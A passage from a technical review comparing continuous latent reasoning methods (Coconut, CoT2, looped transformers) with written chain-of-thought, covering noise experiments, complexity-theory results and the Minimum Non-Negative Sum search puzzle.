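The experiments use GPT-2 Small with six continuous thoughts. On a GSM8K problem about selling duck eggs, Coconut's index stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, compared with about 1 for written reasoning. On a ProsQA question, it stayed below 0.6. Each result comes from one problem and one random seed. GPT-2 splits ProsQA's invented names into several tokens, so the index there measures certainty about a fragment of a name rather than about a branch.

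The ProsQA result is also hard to reconcile with the readouts by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found little sign of competing options over 300 questions. Training may explain some of the difference. Zou and colleagues trained on 2,000 ProsQA questions instead of the usual 17,886, and a model trained on so few may be less confident in the answer.

They then added random noise to the hidden states and plotted accuracy as a fraction of the noise-free score. On GSM8K, accuracy with written reasoning held steady at low noise and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's accuracy fell from the start. Coconut kept more of its accuracy on ProsQA than on GSM8K.

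The comparison between Coconut and text is uneven because the noise enters at different places. In Coconut, noise enters every thought and passes into the next one as input. In text, noise enters after the last layer, just before the model picks a token, so it can't affect the next step unless it changes that token. The set-up itself therefore creates the reset that the experiment is meant to demonstrate. When Cui and colleagues put much stronger noise into the last token before the answer, the text model was the one that collapsed.

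The difference between the two tasks is more credible, because Cui and colleagues found it too. Zou and colleagues suggest that a search tolerates small deviations because many nearby vectors still lead to a valid answer. A simpler explanation, suggested by the removal tests of Dilgren and Wiegreffe, among others, is that fine-tuned GPT-2 hardly needs its vectors on ProsQA.

### Parallel steps and random samples

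A different theory divides tasks by how much of the work a model can do in parallel. Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, represent a problem as a graph of small operations, with an arrow wherever one operation needs another's result. The graph's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of dependent operations. They prove that written reasoning can solve such a problem in a number of steps proportional to the graph's size, and continuous reasoning in a number proportional to its depth.

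Carmen's puzzle problem is solved by 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. Neither multiplication depends on the other, so the problem has three operations but a depth of only two. A model with suitable vectors could do both multiplications at once and then add. In John's grass problem, each of the four equations depends on the one before it, so size and depth are both four and vectors have no such advantage. Both problems are arithmetic, so the distinction between parallel and sequential steps is not the same as the one between exploring and calculating.

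A model may also fail to use a parallel route when one exists. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded GPT-2's thoughts on Carmen's problem, the number 30 appeared in the second thought, but 40 did not appear until the fifth.

Xu and Sato compare continuous and written reasoning when both run for about $(\log n)^k$ steps on an input of length $n$. Continuous reasoning can then solve exactly the problems in TC$^k$, the class of problems that a network of logic gates can solve if its size grows no faster than a power of $n$ and its depth no faster than $(\log n)^k$. Written reasoning can solve only problems in TC$^{k-1}$. Continuous reasoning is therefore strictly more powerful at this number of steps, provided that the two classes differ, which is a standard but unproven assumption.

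However, working in parallel requires enough capacity in the vectors and the network. The theorem allows both to grow with the problem, and even allows a different model for each input length, but GPT-2 has 768 numbers per vector whether a problem has two operations or 200. The theorem also shows only that some set of weights could do the computation, not that training will find them.

Text has its own advantage when a model can choose tokens at random. For example, to estimate how many ways a network can be colored so that no two connected points match, a text model can write out random attempts and estimate the total from them. Continuous reasoning, as Xu and Sato define it, has no randomness until it produces an output token. If some problems have efficient random approximations but no efficient deterministic ones, text models can count and sample in cases where continuous ones can't.

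This can't explain why Coconut did worse than the text model on GSM8K. In the original comparison, the text model always wrote its most likely token, so it didn't use randomness either. The theorem also doesn't cover continuous methods that add randomness to the vectors.

For their experiments, Xu and Sato used looped transformers, which reuse the same layers on each pass, because these were easier to train than Coconut. They compared them with text models that had a limited number of steps. Three of their four tasks are shown here, with accuracy in percent:

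| Task | Looped, 4 passes | Looped, 8 passes | Text, 32 steps | Text, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a path connects two nodes | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Finding the cheapest way to turn one string into another | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

With the most steps tested, text is slightly ahead on the graph task and 17.2 points behind on arithmetic, the reverse of the pattern on ProsQA and GSM8K. The text models were limited to shortened chains, so 82.5% isn't the best that text could do, and the expressions don't need to be extracted from a word problem. Even so, high accuracy seems possible when calculating in vectors.

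### An arithmetic puzzle that needs a search

ProsQA needs no arithmetic, and GSM8K problems usually need little search, so comparing results on the two can't separate the effect of search from the effect of arithmetic. *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle that needs both. In the Minimum Non-Negative Sum task (MNNS), the model gets a list of numbers and must put a plus or minus in front of each to make the total as small as possible without being negative.

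With 2, 1 and 4, there are eight ways to choose the signs. The totals are 7, 5, 3, 1, -1, -3, -5 and -7, so the smallest non-negative total is 1, from -2-1+4. A model that starts with +2 can do no better than 5, but the first number alone doesn't show that. *MUX* (2026) describes the task as a breadth-first search in which each node is a running total, with one edge for adding the next number and another for subtracting it. The arithmetic also has to be exact, because the neighboring totals 3 and -1 are both wrong.

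Gozeten and colleagues trained a method called CoT2 to keep all the running totals in one vector. Like Latent-GRPO, it builds each vector by adding up token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities. But CoT2 also gets a target for every step:

| Step | Totals in the target | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 | 2, -2 | 1/2 |
| After 1 | 3, 1, -1, -3 | 1/4 |
| After 4 | 1 (the answer) | 1 |

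The text model learns only the correct path, which is -2, -3, 1. Gozeten and colleagues trained small GPT-2 networks from random weights, with vectors of 32 numbers. They used two layers for MNNS and four for a version of ProsQA in which every category is a single token. The MNNS questions had four numbers from 1 to 9, and the scores are averages over five runs:

| Method | MNNS (%) | ProsQA (%) |
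|---|---|---|
| CoT2 | 98.94 | 93.37 |
| Coconut | 92.58 | 90.03 |
| Written reasoning | 84.92 | 68.50 |
| Direct answer | 68.35 | 54.91 |

Coconut beat written reasoning by 7.7 points on MNNS, so it can do well on a task that requires exact arithmetic. The paper also reports results on ProntoQA, but it gives CoT2 a score of 98.01% in one table and 75.36% in another for what appears to be the same model.

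CoT2's 14-point lead over text is harder to interpret. Its training targets describe the whole search, while the text model is trained on one finished path and has to choose the first sign before it has searched, the same disadvantage it has on ProsQA. A text model trained to write out all the running totals would be a fairer baseline. Coconut's smaller lead could come partly from its staged curriculum, since the comparison includes no pause-token control.

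Some MNNS questions also have a shortcut. With five numbers between 11 and 19, the answer is nearly always the sum of the three smallest minus the sum of the two largest. For 11, 12, 14, 17 and 18, that gives 37 - 35 = 2 without any search. On those questions, a text model did better when trained on only one step of the correct path than on more of it. With numbers from 5 to 13, training on the full path worked best. Direct answers were correct 68% of the time on the main version of the task, so many of its questions may not need written steps or vectors.

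The width of the vectors limits how many paths they can hold. Gozeten and colleagues varied the number of paths in the training targets, keeping those whose final totals were closest to zero. One path is ordinary written reasoning, and 16 is every possible path for four numbers:

| Paths in the target | Width 16 (%) | Width 24 (%) | Width 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.48 | 70.43 | 84.92 |
| 4 | 64.20 | 88.31 | 99.04 |
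| 8 | 67.42 | 95.81 | 99.08 |
| 16 | 55.27 | 96.56 | 98.94 |

At a width of 16, a model meant to hold every path did no better than one that followed a single path, and holding eight paths worked best. At a width of 32, holding four or more paths gave nearly perfect results.

Gozeten and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can solve MNNS for $n$ numbers if its vectors have length

$$d = 2^{n+1} + n + 2$$

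The first term gives every running total its own place in the vector, and the rest encodes position. Four numbers would require a width of 38, so the trained models found something more compact. The required width roughly doubles with each extra number, so GPT-2 Small's width of 768 would be enough for eight numbers but not nine. Under a separate worst-case bound, reliably reading $B$ states out of $v$ possible ones takes a width on the order of $B \log(v/B)$, which is much smaller but still grows with the number of paths.

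These vectors are direct evidence against the idea that uncommitted vectors can't calculate precisely. In a one-layer version of the model, the entropies after the first three numbers were 0.69, 1.37 and 1.96, equivalent to an even spread over about 2.0, 3.9 and 7.1 totals, close to the intended 2, 4 and 8. An even spread over eight totals has a Symbolic Index of 0.125, lower than any value Zou and colleagues observed on GSM8K, but the two-layer model trained on the same targets got almost every answer right.

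One likely reason is that CoT2 learns the correct mixture for every step and builds its vectors only from the embeddings of known totals. An error can change the weights in the mixture, but it can't turn a 3 into something between 3 and 4 that has no embedding. Coconut feeds back a raw hidden state, and nothing keeps that state near a whole number. The puzzles also use only four small numbers, so errors have few steps in which to build up.

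### Which models show a trade-off

The exploration half of Zou and colleagues' theory has little support in fine-tuned GPT-2, because the model scores about as well on ProsQA without its continuous thoughts. The calculation half fits Coconut better, because its score on GSM8K does depend on the thoughts and falls a lot when noise is added to them.

But continuous reasoning as such doesn't cause that weakness. CODI also feeds its hidden states back, after passing each one through a small trained network. On GPT-2, it matches written reasoning on GSM8K. Improving the arithmetic doesn't have to hurt performance on ProsQA much. When Cui and colleagues mixed the training stages, Coconut gained seven points on GSM8K, if that disputed figure holds, and lost 0.4 points on ProsQA.

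Having to commit to specific words doesn't stop larger text models from solving ProsQA either. SmolLM2-1.7B reached 98.3% by writing one step after another, so choosing words wasn't what held GPT-2 back.

The theory has more support in networks of a few layers trained from scratch on a single task. In these networks, uncommitted vectors can help with a search, which is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' proof that a two-layer model with enough thoughts can decide which node is reachable. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training could produce such vectors in a simplified two-layer transformer. The analysis centres on a score for how strongly the model follows the connections it finds from its current nodes. Under mild assumptions, this score stays bounded during training, so the model uses local connections without committing to one branch.

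Even in these small networks, though, less commitment isn't always better for a search. Gozeten and colleagues took one-layer models that had learned MNNS from single written paths and trained them further with reinforcement learning. At each intermediate step, the model sampled $K$ tokens and averaged their embeddings, so $K = 1$ is ordinary text:

| Width | Before (%) | $K = 1$ (%) | $K = 3$ (%) | $K = 6$ (%) |
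|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39.76 | 49.01 | 52.60 | 49.69 |
| 32 | 43.50 | 51.61 | 55.66 | 50.38 |

With the same kind of training, averaging three tokens beat ordinary text by about four points at both widths. These figures use the best validation score from each run, so all the scores are biased upward. In the narrower model with $K = 3$, entropy fell at every step, from 0.37 to 0.06 at the first and from 0.75 to 0.21 at the second. The model improved at a search task while committing earlier, probably because it had learned which signs were worth trying.
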